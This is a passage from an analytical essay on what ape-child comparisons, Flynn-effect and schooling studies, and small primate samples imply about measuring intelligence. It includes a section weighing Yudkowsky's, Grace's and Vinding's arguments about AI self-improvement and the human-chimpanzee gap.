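Percentages in different rows aren't comparable, because a subject who guesses will get a third or a half of the answers right on some tasks and none on others.

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results strongly support the cultural hypothesis and give no support to the general one. But they noted that the children also did better at the physical tasks that required them to infer a hidden cause, such as food rattling in a cup. They suggested that the distinctive human ability might be understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

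The tie between children and chimpanzees in the physical domain depends on a tool-use task with a stick, which each subject tried only once. That trial counts for a quarter of the score for understanding causes. Without it, the children average 80 percent on that scale and the chimpanzees 63, and the children lead by about 5 points in the physical domain as a whole. Copying a demonstration affects the results even more, because its three trials make up a third of the social score. Without them, the children's lead in the social domain shrinks from 38 points to 20. These adjusted leads still fit the cultural hypothesis better than the hypothesis that children have a uniform advantage, but the contrast between 20 points and 5 is much weaker than between 38 and zero.

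### Unequal upbringing, unequal tests

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) argue in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that such studies can't isolate the effect of species. They examined nine comparisons of apes with children, including the 2007 study, and found that the groups also differed in testing location, recruitment, test procedures and relevant experience. In eight of the nine, they also differed in age. Apes from institutions had seen much less pointing, showing and handing over of objects than children see in daily life, yet the researchers who ran the comparisons attributed the children's better scores to evolution.

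They compare this with a mistake in early intelligence testing. The psychologist Carl Brigham found that immigrants to the United States scored higher the longer they had lived there. He concluded that earlier immigrants came from more intelligent stock, but the obvious explanation was that they knew more English and more about American customs. Brigham later withdrew the claim.

Small differences in procedure can greatly affect results. In one of the nine studies, experimenters placed out-of-reach toys less than 2 metres from one-year-old children but out-of-reach food 6 metres from apes. About half the children pointed from where they were. None of the apes gestured until it had moved as close to the food as it could. The experimenters concluded that only humans grasp what they share with a partner in communication. When Leavens's team showed food to 166 chimpanzees at roughly the distances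 used with the children, about half signalled from where they were.

Studies also differ in whether a barrier separates the subject from the experimenter. *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions* deals with the object-choice task, in which a person points to or looks at one of several containers and the subject has to choose the right one. It cites a review of 71 studies, which found that experimenters had put a barrier between themselves and 99 percent of the primates, but fewer than 1 percent of the dogs. The few dogs behind a barrier did worse than the others in the same study. Children aged 18 and 36 months got almost everything right with or without a barrier, though with scores that high, any effect of the barrier would be hard to detect.

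This objection is weaker against the 2007 study than Leavens and colleagues suggest, because Herrmann's team did seat the children behind a Plexiglas window. Some apes had the same kind of window, and others had a mesh panel.

Upbringing is harder to equalise. The review *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes adult chimpanzees that had spent their first two years in impoverished conditions. They adjusted less well than mother-raised chimpanzees when the rewarded choice changed, even though both groups had lived at the same facility for the previous six years. Infant chimpanzees with enriched nursery care developed better social skills than those with standard care. Young apes also learn from adults of their own species, so an orphan that grew up with other orphans may lack what it would have learned from those adults, as well as what humans teach one another.

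The primatologist Christophe Boesch was a co-director with Michael Tomasello at the Max Planck institute where Herrmann worked. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* recounts that he accused researchers of a double standard about culture. He said they assume that differences between human groups are cultural, but demand proof of imitation or teaching when ape groups differ. Comparisons of individuals have the same problem if researchers attribute to species differences what a child learned from her culture or how a poor upbringing affected an ape.

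Herrmann and colleagues had answered some of these points in advance. Their apes had grown up in close contact with people, in the richest surroundings available to captive apes. Earlier studies with the same social tasks had found that using a human partner instead of another ape made no significant difference. The apes were also bolder than the children around new people and objects, and boldness did not predict their social scores.

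The tie on physical tasks is some evidence that cages or strange experimenters didn't depress the apes' performance generally, since the chimpanzees should then have done badly at those tasks too. But it doesn't rule out experience that helps only with social tasks. Someone who has never seen people point will be at a disadvantage when the answer depends on a pointing finger, but not when it depends on which cup rattles.

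### Apes that grew up with people

An enculturated ape has grown up among humans, with human objects, routines and communication. Such apes belong in the top-right cell of the invented table. In one of the nine studies, Tomasello and colleagues compared eight apes with 48 children aged two and a half to three, and the children were better on average at using a pointing gesture to find a hidden object. Two of the apes, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, were enculturated. Leavens compared just these two with the children and found that they did about as well. Averaging them with the other six apes had hidden the effect of upbringing.

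Enculturated apes also point in ways that Tomasello and colleagues had described as exclusively human, namely to inform or to share an interest rather than only to ask for things. Leavens and colleagues list counterexamples to the claim that apes never do this. Gua, a chimpanzee who lived with a human family, pointed to her nose when someone asked where it was, and several bonobos with language training have pointed to inform people. Tomasello's colleagues Malinda Carpenter and Josep Call responded that no ape has unequivocally gestured just to share attention. Leavens and colleagues answer that nobody can establish this motive in an infant who can't talk either, so Carpenter and Call are holding apes to a stricter standard.

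They also count the 2007 result as refuted by a later study. But they call a result refuted when some apes are shown to have the behaviour in question. That disproves a claim that apes can't do something, but we still don't know how large the average difference between humans and apes would be after equal upbringings.

Humans and apes differ greatly in language. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) describes a project that gave a child and a bonobo similar experience with spoken language and a symbol keyboard. Over nine months, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes (the smallest units of meaning), while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than he produced, and could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water". But he had trouble with requests that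 joined two objects, such as a request to give someone both the peas and the sweet potatoes.

A human upbringing can bring some apes level with small children at simple pointing tasks, but not in language. These cases involve only a handful of animals, many of them intensively trained, so we can infer little from them about how an average ape would respond. They do show that a captive ape's score is a poor estimate of what its species can do, which is a problem for using apes as a fixed point on a scale of intelligence.

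### Two explanations of the gap

Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that people pass on and improve over generations, until it exceeds anything one person could invent. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains human success mainly by this process. Tomasello concentrates on the skills that let a child take part in it. He and his co-authors wrote in the 2007 study that early social skills act as a "bootstrap" for the rest of human thought. A child uses them to learn a language, then practical skills from experts and, in many societies, writing and mathematics at school. Tomasello and his co-authors expect a child who grew up outside any culture to develop few distinctively human skills.

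Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute the gap between humans and other primates to information capacity, which is how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts per unit of time. They reject the idea that the gap comes from one special skill, social or otherwise. On their account, human embryos produce cortical neurons for longer than other primate embryos do, which increased this general capacity without adding a new mental organ.

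They use patterns to explain how a difference in the amount of memory could become a difference in kind. An animal that can hold only three items in mind can see A, B, A, but it needs a fourth item to see that AB has repeated. Without that, it can at best memorise the items. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" and a rule that connects two people with two beliefs also involve four items. A slightly larger memory would therefore make many subjects understandable at once.

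Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite a theorem about computers. If the memory available for an input of length *n* grows more slowly than log(log *n*), the computer can recognise only patterns that a machine with fixed memory could recognise. This proves that more memory can change what a computer can do, but it applies less directly to apes and humans than they imply, because it concerns how memory grows as inputs get longer without limit. Human and ape brains both have finite memories, and the theorem does not cover the effect of making a finite memory two or three times larger, so the four-item argument is better support.

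The two explanations lead to different expectations.

| | If specialised social skills explain the gap | If information capacity explains the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Toddlers and apes | Toddlers lead mainly in social tasks | Toddlers lead wherever a task involves enough information |
| Learning an arbitrary rule alone | Little difference before culture has had its effect | Humans are faster from early childhood |
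| Where apes fail | At tasks that depend on other minds | At longer or more complex versions of any task |
| Apes in human culture | Limited by how they learn from others | Limited by how much they can hold in mind |

The toddler study supports Tomasello's side, while Cantlon and Piantadosi's best evidence comes from simple learning tasks with no social content. In oddity learning, an animal finds food under whichever of three wooden objects differs from the other two. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90 percent accuracy and monkeys 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children aged three to five took 203, and six-year-olds took 96. People can also learn more than 2,500 pictures in five hours, whereas baboons took three to five years to learn between 3,500 and 5,000. The chimpanzee Ayumu's quick memory for numerals is a possible counterexample, but the chimpanzees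 in the study that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe had practised such a task for a year, and with six numerals they got 65 percent right, compared with 80 percent for people.

These figures have the same confound as the original comparison. The children in the oddity experiments were older than Herrmann's toddlers and had been using language for years, probably including words like "same" and "different". Cantlon and Piantadosi report that children under four can compare relations only if someone gives them a label for the relation, and that chimpanzees manage similar problems after they have learned tokens for "same" and "different". So part of the children's speed may come from words, which are inherited culture, rather than from larger capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that symbols help any species by packing information more tightly, and that humans can learn far more of them.

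Capacity could also explain the social results. Learning by watching may demand more memory than trial and error, because the learner has to keep up with another person's pace and can't repeat a step at will. In an experiment with a three-stage puzzle box, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages from others, but only children aged three to four learned the third. Limited capacity for information would produce this result, though a supporter of the cultural account could say instead that the children were better at imitation.

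A more direct test would have each species learn the same thing both alone and by watching others. Specialised social skills would better explain the gap if apes were far behind only when they watched, while a difference in capacity would be the better explanation if they were equally far behind in both conditions. Cantlon and Piantadosi note that researchers rarely make this comparison between species.

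The accounts can also be combined. Cantlon and Piantadosi think that an increasingly demanding culture may have favoured larger capacity, which then let people learn more culture. Their main objection to cultural accounts is that they don't explain how human minds changed. If they are right, capacity in bits might offer a measure that doesn't refer to any species, but they say it is difficult to measure directly. They add that two species could have the same capacity for simple visual features but different capacities for recognising objects, so a single figure would again depend on arbitrary weights.

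### Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution

The cause of the gap between humans and chimpanzees matters to forecasts about AI, because the gap is the standard example of what better brains can achieve. If a modest improvement in brains is why humans have been to the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, a modest improvement on human minds might have equally dramatic results.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives a careful version of this argument. He asks what would happen if an AI repeatedly used its intelligence to improve its own design. Progress would stall if each improvement made the next much harder, but otherwise the AI could quickly become far more capable than people. Nobody had observed such a process, so Yudkowsky looked to human evolution for evidence of how hard it is to improve a mind that is already fairly intelligent.

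He starts with how much energy brains use. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with less energy. If extra thought had little value, evolution would shrink the brain and use the saved energy elsewhere, for instance in the immune system. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew, so extra thought must have remained worth the energy it required.

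He then considers the time involved. On his figures, it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to get to *Homo sapiens*. If each advance had been far harder than the last, the later step should have taken much longer. He recognises that natural selection may have favoured intelligence more strongly in the later period, which would make the same progress look easier than it was. But he thinks population genetics limits how far this can go:

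chance that a helpful mutation spreads to the whole population ≈ 2*s*

average time it takes ≈ 2 ln(*N*) / *s* generations

Here *s* is the mutation's reproductive advantage and *N* is the population size. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with an advantage of 3 percent has a 6 percent chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.3 percent, it has a 0.6 percent chance and needs about 8,750 generations. If improvements to the brain had brought smaller and smaller advantages, evolution would have almost stopped, and Yudkowsky sees no sign of that. He concludes that intelligence probably doesn't become sharply harder to improve just above the human level.

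The weak step in the argument is inferring gains in intelligence from reproductive advantage. The formulas put a lower limit on how much a mutation helped its carriers to reproduce, not on how much it improved their thinking. Yudkowsky allows that a small improvement in thinking can bring a large reproductive advantage, for example if people compete to mate with whoever seems slightly cleverer. Cumulative culture could have the same effect on a larger scale. A mutation that makes children slightly better at learning from others is of little use in a group with nothing to teach, but it could save lives in one that knows how to make fire and detoxify plants. The advantage would grow as the group's knowledge grew, even if each mutation improved the brain by less than the one before.

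Yudkowsky himself considers a related objection. There are many more humans than chimpanzees, and humans can share what they learn. The more of the Moon landing we credit to population size and writing, the less we can credit to individual brains. If the ability to accumulate knowledge was a threshold our ancestors crossed once, a better brain could not bring the same gain again.

He replies that communication and intelligence depend on each other, since chimpanzees that could transmit their skills perfectly would probably still never discover linear algebra. He adds that humans may be only slightly past the threshold. People lose much of what they know when they put it into words, whereas AIs might copy complete skills from one to another. Later improvements in communication can matter too, as the printing press had enormous effects even though people could already speak and write. He accepts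 that our ancestors crossed important thresholds but thinks it very unlikely that none remain.

### The Stone Age genius

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) disputes the premise that humans owe their success to individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the world. Most of Bob's advantages came from the intelligence of the many people who lived between Alice's time and his. He also benefits from banks, the internet and other means of coordinating with strangers.

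Grace infers that an AI as intelligent as a person would achieve almost nothing on its own, just as people without culture live much like other animals. An AI twice as intelligent as anyone would not have technology twice as good, because one individual adds so little to what people have built up together. Building the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though they included John von Neumann, whom she describes as a mythically smart scientist.

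Her example compares two people with the same kind of brain, as in the bottom row of the invented table. It is convincing evidence that culture makes a huge difference to what a human can do. But it can't show that the brain matters little, because a chimpanzee living in Bob's house still would not order the drinks. The enculturated apes had access to much of the culture of the people who raised them but took up only a small part of it.

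### Can the step be repeated?

Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the human advantage includes two steps that can only happen once: from no symbolic language to one in which people can represent and develop complex ideas, and from no cumulative technology to technology that each generation improves. After people have worked out the basics of physics and biology, a more intelligent species could refine them, but it could not repeat the step from having no theories. He points out that most of this change happened between early and modern humans, who had roughly similar potential to learn. The change is therefore a poor guide to what improving one brain or one machine would do.

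Vinding also challenges the view that all humans are close together on a scale of intelligence, with vast room above them. Chess ratings run from about 300 for a beginner to 2,882 for Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would reach about 3,600. The best human would then be much closer to perfection than to a beginner. This is some evidence about chess, but ratings measure the odds of winning, and perfect play probably leads to a draw, which limits how far ahead anyone can get. Vinding admits that chess doesn't represent all abilities.

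The main claim is true in the limited sense that nobody can acquire a first language twice. But as Yudkowsky had already remarked, all progress consists of things that happen once, such as the invention of the steam engine. An unrepeatable step may still be followed by a comparable one. Vinding must also show that future steps will be smaller, and his examples from physics and biology support this only for knowledge that people have already largely worked out. Yudkowsky's candidates for future steps, such as minds that can copy skills directly or redesign themselves, concern different abilities. Neither author can settle the matter from the gap between humans and chimpanzees, because that gap results from thresholds already crossed.

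Both Grace's and Vinding's arguments also allow for machines inheriting human culture. Developers train language models on huge amounts of human writing, so a new model, unlike Alice, starts with much of the culture Bob inherited. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at extracting what humanity knows and at coordinating with one another. That would put them in an even stronger position than the usual argument from individual intelligence suggests.

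She adds several caveats. People learn some things by copying habits or working alongside others, and a factory contains knowledge that its owner may never have seen in writing. Much of a person's power depends on whether others will hire, pay, trust or listen to them, and people may not treat machines the same way. If an AI's owners keep what it earns, it may add a lot to the common stock without gaining much power itself.

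The bonobo's progress with language showed that access to culture isn't enough without the ability to absorb it. How much a machine gains from human knowledge will therefore depend partly on its capacity to learn, and we can't work out from the difference between humans and apes how much more knowledge would make up for a weaker capacity to learn.

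## How schooling and culture change human test scores

Researchers who compare apes or machines with humans usually take the human score from people who went to school in an industrialised country in recent decades. If those people's great-grandparents, or people who never went to school, would have scored very differently, then the "human level" partly describes one time and place.

### A century of rising scores

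A new generation given an old intelligence test usually scores higher than the original sample did. James Flynn first documented this systematically in the 1980s, and it is now known as the Flynn effect. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost four million people tested between 1909 and 2013.

| Type of test | Example | Average gain in IQ points per year |
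|---|---|---|
| Fluid (reasoning) | Continue 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0.41 |
| Spatial | Recognise a cube after a rotation | 0.30 |
| Full-scale (several types together) | A whole test battery | 0.28 |
| Crystallised (knowledge) | Name a country's capital | 0.21 |

At 0.28 points a year, full-scale IQ rose by about 29 points, or about two standard deviations, between 1909 and 2013. An average person in 2013 would have an IQ of about 129 by the standards of 1909, and an average person in 1909 would have an IQ of about 71 by the standards of 2013. Psychologists generally treat a score of about 70 as a possible sign of intellectual disability. It's hard to believe that half of all adults in 1909 were close to that level or below it, so scores from different generations can't be measurements of the same fixed quantity.

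Scores on fluid tests rose about twice as fast as scores on tests of knowledge, even though fluid tests are supposed to require almost no prior knowledge. Removing facts and vocabulary from a test therefore doesn't necessarily remove the influence of culture. This is a problem for Chollet's grid puzzles, which also leave out learned knowledge.

The rise was uneven. Full-scale scores went up by about 0.72 points a year between the world wars but only 0.21 during the Second World War. Fluid gains slowed to 0.22 points a year after 1985, and crystallised gains almost stopped after 1987. Researchers have suggested many causes, including schooling, smaller families, better nutrition, less disease and a greater willingness to guess, but no single cause seems sufficient. Pietschnig and Voracek cite studies in which children's scores had risen before they started school, and others in which large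 gains remained after researchers accounted for education or for changes in how people take tests.

### The reversal in Norway

Scores have also fallen. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites a review that found declines in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. The average could fall because individuals are doing worse than they would have done earlier, or because the mix of families has changed, for instance if parents with lower scores are having more children.

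Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, separated these explanations by comparing the scores of full brothers among Norwegian military conscripts born between 1962 and 1991. The average score rose at first, then began to fall among men born after 1975. A change in which families have children can lower the national average, but it can't make younger brothers score lower than older ones. Both the rise and the fall appeared within families, so Bratsberg and Rogeberg conclude that environmental factors drove both trends and that any genetic effect was negligible, although their analysis doesn't identify the factors. The average human score can therefore move in either direction within thirty years with no relevant change in human biology.

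### Did people become more intelligent?

The rise in scores is a rise in ability only if the tests measure ability in the same way in both generations being compared, a property called measurement invariance. Each subtest must have the same sensitivity (points gained per unit of ability) and the same baseline (score expected at zero ability) in both generations.

Comparing several subtests can reveal a change that would be missed with only one. Suppose three subtests have sensitivities of 1, 2 and 3. If ability has risen by 2 units and nothing else has changed, average scores should rise by 2, 4 and 6 points. If they rise by 2, 4 and 12 instead, no single increase in ability fits all three. The simplest explanation is that the third subtest's baseline has risen by 6 points.

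The sensitivities in this example are the same in both generations, so a researcher who checked only those would miss the problem. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, warn that many researchers consider this check sufficient, and show why they must also test whether the baselines are equal.

Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, applied this method to five sets of results. Three were Dutch: an intelligence test for adults from 1967 and 1999, an aptitude test from 1984 and 1995, and a test for children from 1982 and 1993. The other two came from other researchers' published studies. Wicherts and colleagues concluded that invariance between generations was "untenable". Some but not all subtests showed uniform bias, which is a fixed difference in expected score between people of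 equal ability from different generations, like the extra 6 points in the example.

People may still have gained some ability. Gains on the unbiased subtests could reflect a real improvement, and even gains on a biased one could reflect a real skill. If schools started teaching mental rotation, pupils would get better at it, but their scores on that subtest would exaggerate any change in their general ability. The result rules out reading a gain of 15 points in total score as a gain of one standard deviation in intelligence.

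Researchers have not agreed on whether the gains in test scores are gains in *g*. Pietschnig and Voracek list some studies in which scores rose more on the subtests most closely related to *g*, some in which they rose less on those subtests, and some that found no connection.

*Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that Norwegian scores fell sharply in arithmetic and vocabulary. One proposed explanation is that people now leave calculations to digital devices and the vocabulary test has become outdated. The review also cites a recent invariance study, which suggests that changes in the test's properties and more specialised abilities may explain the trends better than changes in general ability.

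### What a year of school adds

Schooling is the cultural influence that researchers have measured best. They can't just compare people with more and less education, because children who do well on tests also tend to stay in school longer. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob published a meta-analysis of studies designed to avoid this problem. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease* reports that it combined 142 estimates from 42 data sets with more than 600,000 people. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives the meta-analysis's results for three kinds of comparison.

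| People compared | Estimated gain in IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.23 |
| People who did and did not have to spend an extra year in basic education | 2.06 |
| People with the same earlier test score who then took more or less higher education | 1.20 |

The first comparison works because two children born only a few weeks apart may differ by a whole year of schooling. The second often uses school reforms. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and different areas made the change at different times, essentially at random. Researchers could therefore compare young men from areas that had made the change with those from areas that hadn't. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports that, among over 100,000 men who took an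 IQ test for military service at 19, each extra year of school added about 3.7 points.

The third comparison is the weakest, because one earlier score is an imperfect measure of a person's ability. Suppose that people who later go to university have a true average of 110 and others have 100, and that 80 percent of the variance in scores within each group reflects real differences in ability. A future student who scores 105 probably had slightly bad luck, and our best estimate of her ability is 110 + 0.8 × (105 − 110) = 106. For someone from the other group with the same score, it is 100 + 0.8 × (105 − 100) = 104. These estimates differ by 2 points before university, so matching people by score would make that difference look like an effect of university.

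*Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used Mendelian randomisation, which treats genetic variants associated with longer education as a natural experiment. It estimated that each additional year of schooling raises intelligence scores by 0.16 standard deviations, or about 2.4 IQ points. It also found that higher intelligence leads to more education.

These figures are averages for one extra year in particular circumstances, so we can't multiply them by the number of years in a whole school career. Twelve years at 5.23 points would be 63 points, a gain no study has shown. But even 2 points a year is enough to affect comparisons between groups. If the effect stayed constant, a population that gained five years of schooling would gain about 10 points, a third of the century's rise.

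None of these designs shows exactly what has improved. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that school mainly teaches knowledge and procedures, which can also help with reasoning and memory by providing better strategies and test-taking skills. It also suggests that schooling might exercise working memory enough to change the brain. There is no reason to expect a machine to have a person's test-taking skills, so comparisons between the two depend on which of these improvements the person's score reflects.

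### Children who have never been to school

Most of this research compares people with more and less schooling. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The cultural construction of “executive function”*, also tested children with no schooling. Executive function is the mental control people use to hold information in mind, resist a habit or switch between rules. It is one of the ten faculties in Google DeepMind's framework, and psychologists usually assume it develops much the same way everywhere.

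The researchers gave standard tasks to children in Britain, Tsimane children in Bolivia, and children from closely related communities in the Kunene region of Namibia and Angola. The Tsimane children's teachers often don't share a language with them. Some of the Kunene children attended good schools and others had never been to school. In the card task, a child sorts cards by one feature, such as colour, and then must switch to another, such as shape. In the hand game, the child must make a fist when the experimenter shows an open palm, and show an open palm when the experimenter makes a fist.

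| | Britain | Kunene, schooled | Bolivia, limited schooling | Kunene, unschooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children tested | 76 | 70 | 73 | 64 |
| Average age | 7.7 | 11.7 | 10.6 | 9.7 |
| Children over 10 who kept sorting by the old rule | 0% | 2% | 19% | 35% |
| Hand game, 15 trials (difference from Britain) | – | −1.6 | −1.8 | −3.1 |
| Words repeated in order (difference from Britain) | – | −1.2 | −0.9 | −1.4 |
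| Foods, animals etc. named in two minutes (difference from Britain) | – | −13.1 | −15.0 | −14.8 |

The differences in the last three rows are adjusted for age and sex. In Britain, almost every child over five switched rules on the card task. The 35 percent for unschooled children is only seven out of 20, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it is far higher than the figure for schooled children from the same region (one out of 41).

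On the memory test, only seven of the 207 children outside Britain could repeat more than four words, compared with 27 of the 76 British children, even though the British children were the youngest group on average. Kroupin and colleagues suggest that people may need strategies such as silent rehearsal to repeat more than four words, and that these strategies may not develop without particular cultural experience. If so, a comparison of memory between schooled humans and apes measures those strategies as well as memory capacity.

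School can't account for all of this. On repeating and naming words, the schooled Kunene children scored much closer to their unschooled neighbours than to the British children. Something else about life in an industrialised society seems to matter, though the naming result may just reflect a larger vocabulary. The Kunene children also weren't assigned to school at random, and families who send their children to school may differ in other ways. Kroupin and colleagues accept that the causal role of schooling still needs confirmation.

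At least 90 percent of each group passed the comprehension checks on the card task, and everyone passed them on the hand game, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the results. It is also implausible that the children were several years behind in development, because ten-year-olds in rural Kunene routinely look after livestock and younger siblings, which requires far more control than sorting cards. Kroupin and colleagues imagine a psychologist from a herding people who treats cattle-herding as a basic test of the mind and finds that children in Boston do very badly at it. She could turn the test into a video game to make it fairer, but it would still test a skill that Boston children have little reason to develop.

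Joseph Henrich, one of Kroupin's co-authors, had made a broader criticism in 2010 with Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan. They argued that psychologists draw conclusions about humans in general from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, who are often unusual compared with the rest of humanity. The evidence on executive function, for example, is narrow. The most comprehensive list of cross-cultural studies that Kroupin and colleagues could find contained 26, and 23 of those used only samples from industrialised societies with universal schooling. None of the 26 had a sample without any experience of school.

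### Ranks survive, levels don't

Defenders of intelligence testing can reply that in many cultures, people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern called the positive manifold. Scores also predict job performance, health and lifespan. Neither finding would be likely if the tests measured only familiarity with tests.

*Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts* (Niebaum, 2026) makes a similar reply about executive function. Niebaum agrees that cultural factors probably explain the differences between the groups. But Kroupin's data include reading and mathematics results for the schoolchildren in Bolivia and Kunene, and Niebaum concludes from a further analysis that the standard tasks capture meaningful differences among children there too. This is good evidence that the tasks are useful in those schools, but weaker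 evidence that they measure a universal ability, because children who have absorbed more from school would probably do better on both the tasks and the school subjects. In *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum* (2026), Kroupin and colleagues accept that executive function can be both universal and culturally specific, but only under a much broader definition than the traditional one.

The reply is compatible with the evidence for change because correlations don't depend on averages. If everyone in a country gains 10 points on every test, the correlations between the tests stay the same, and so does everyone's rank. In *Executive functions form a single construct and are associated with schooling*, Wray, Kowalski and colleagues (2020) found that tests of executive function in three low- and middle-income countries fitted together as measures of one construct, and that scores were related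 to schooling.

The evidence supports using the tests to rank people who share a language, a school system and a generation. A strong *g* in every country would not show that the average score in any one of them is the natural level for humans. Even within one country, reference samples go out of date. At the past century's average rate of score gains, a person with an IQ of 70 by current standards would get about 76 on a test whose reference sample was twenty years old. Pietschnig and Voracek note that in some countries an IQ score can affect eligibility for special education or even for the death penalty, so a 6-point difference can have serious consequences.

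### Which humans should machines be compared with?

Hendrycks and colleagues compare machines with a well-educated adult, while Burnell and colleagues propose comparing them with a representative sample of adults who have completed upper secondary education. Neither baseline represents humanity as a whole, and the choice of baseline can change a result considerably.

Suppose a machine's raw score on a test equals the average for all adults in a country today, which is an IQ of 100. The table shows the percentage of each of four groups that it would outperform, if scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. The averages for the two educated groups are invented.

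| Comparison group | Group's average on today's scale | People the machine outperforms |
|---|---|---|
| All adults today | 100 | 50% |
| Adults today with upper secondary education | 102.5 | 43% |
| Well-educated adults today | 110 | 25% |
| All adults 50 years ago, with gains of 0.28 points a year | 86 | 82% |

The same machine counts as above the human median when compared with one group and well below it when compared with another. These comparisons are valid only if a score means the same thing in every group, which the Dutch results make doubtful for the last row. A row for adults who had never been to school would be even harder to justify.

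Educated people are a reasonable comparison group because they can read the instructions and because many of the jobs that people want machines to do require education. For a forecast about employment, the best comparison might be people who already do the job. But these reasons don't justify defining general intelligence by the performance of educated people, since adults who never went to school are generally intelligent too. A baseline that leaves them out measures the results of education along with general intelligence. A representative sample of all adults would include them, though only in very small numbers in a country with universal schooling.

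A machine's percentile also depends on when the human sample was tested. If arithmetic scores fall in each new sample, as they did among Norwegian conscripts, a machine's arithmetic percentile will rise even if the machine hasn't changed. Testers could prevent this by always using the same sample, but they would then be comparing new machines with people tested longer and longer ago.

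## How few species and how few independent origins the evidence covers

Even a perfect sample of humanity would cover only one species. Other primates widen the evidence, but how much depends on whether we count the animals in each study, the species tested, or the independent origins of an ability, meaning the number of separate times it evolved.

### How many animals and species

*Collaborative open science as a way to reproducibility and new insights* (Altschul, Beran and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 574 studies of primate cognition published between 2014 and 2019, excluding comparisons with humans, and found a median sample of seven animals. If five of seven apes pass a test (71 percent), the 95 percent confidence interval for the species' true pass rate runs from 29 to 96 percent. A sample of seven can show that some apes have an ability, but not how common it is or exactly how the species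 compares with another.

The same animals also appear in many studies, because captive primates live for decades and often stay at one site. The 184 chimpanzee studies in the review came from only 29 sites, and five sites contributed to 38 percent of them. Apes at one research centre in Leipzig appeared in about 250 papers between 2006 and 2016, according to Altschul, Beran and colleagues (2019), in *Establishing an infrastructure for collaboration in primate cognition research*. Ten studies of the same eight chimpanzees are evidence about eight animals, not 80. Farrar, Voudouris and Clayton (2021), in *Replications, Comparisons, Sampling and the Problem of Representativeness in Animal Cognition Research*, connect unrepresentative samples with pseudoreplication, which means treating related observations as if they were independent. Animals that have taken many tests may also do better simply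 from practice.

Only 2 percent of the studies tried to repeat an earlier finding with different animals. Research on human psychology suggests this gap is serious. *Replicability and Reproducibility in Comparative Psychology* (Stevens, 2017) describes a project that repeated 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97 percent had reported statistically significant results, but only 36 percent of the replications did. Researchers have repeated too few primate studies to estimate the equivalent figure.

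Farrar, Boeckle and Clayton (2020), in *Replications in Comparative Cognition*, warn against expecting barely significant findings to replicate consistently, because published effects are probably too large. A small study reaches significance only when the effect in its sample happens to be large, and journals prefer to publish significant results. They add that an exact replication may not be possible in this field, because a second group of apes will always have a different history from the first.

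The 574 studies covered 69 species, less than 15 percent of the 500 or more primate species. Chimpanzees appeared in 184 studies and rhesus macaques in 152. Gibbons, which are also apes, appeared in two, and the leaf-eating colobine monkeys in three. The review found no studies of tarsiers or bushbabies. These gaps can mislead researchers even about close relatives of well-studied species. For example, rhesus macaques are less tolerant of one another than other macaques are, which may affect their social skills, so findings about them may not apply to macaques in general.

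Only 19 percent of the studies tested more than one species, and a fifth of those didn't compare the species statistically. Most of the evidence on primate intelligence comes from great apes and a few kinds of Old World monkey.

### Why related species don't count separately

Related species resemble each other partly because they inherited the same traits from a common ancestor. Here is an invented example with three apes and three lemurs.

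| | Ape 1 | Ape 2 | Ape 3 | Lemur 1 | Lemur 2 | Lemur 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size (arbitrary units) | 7 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Test score | 8 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Brain size and test score correlate at 0.95 across the six species, but the correlation is zero among the apes and zero among the lemurs. The overall correlation could come from one event, in which the ancestors of the apes acquired both larger brains and some other trait that helps with the test, such as better control of their hands. If so, the six species provide only one useful comparison between two lineages, which is not strong evidence that bigger brains produce better scores.

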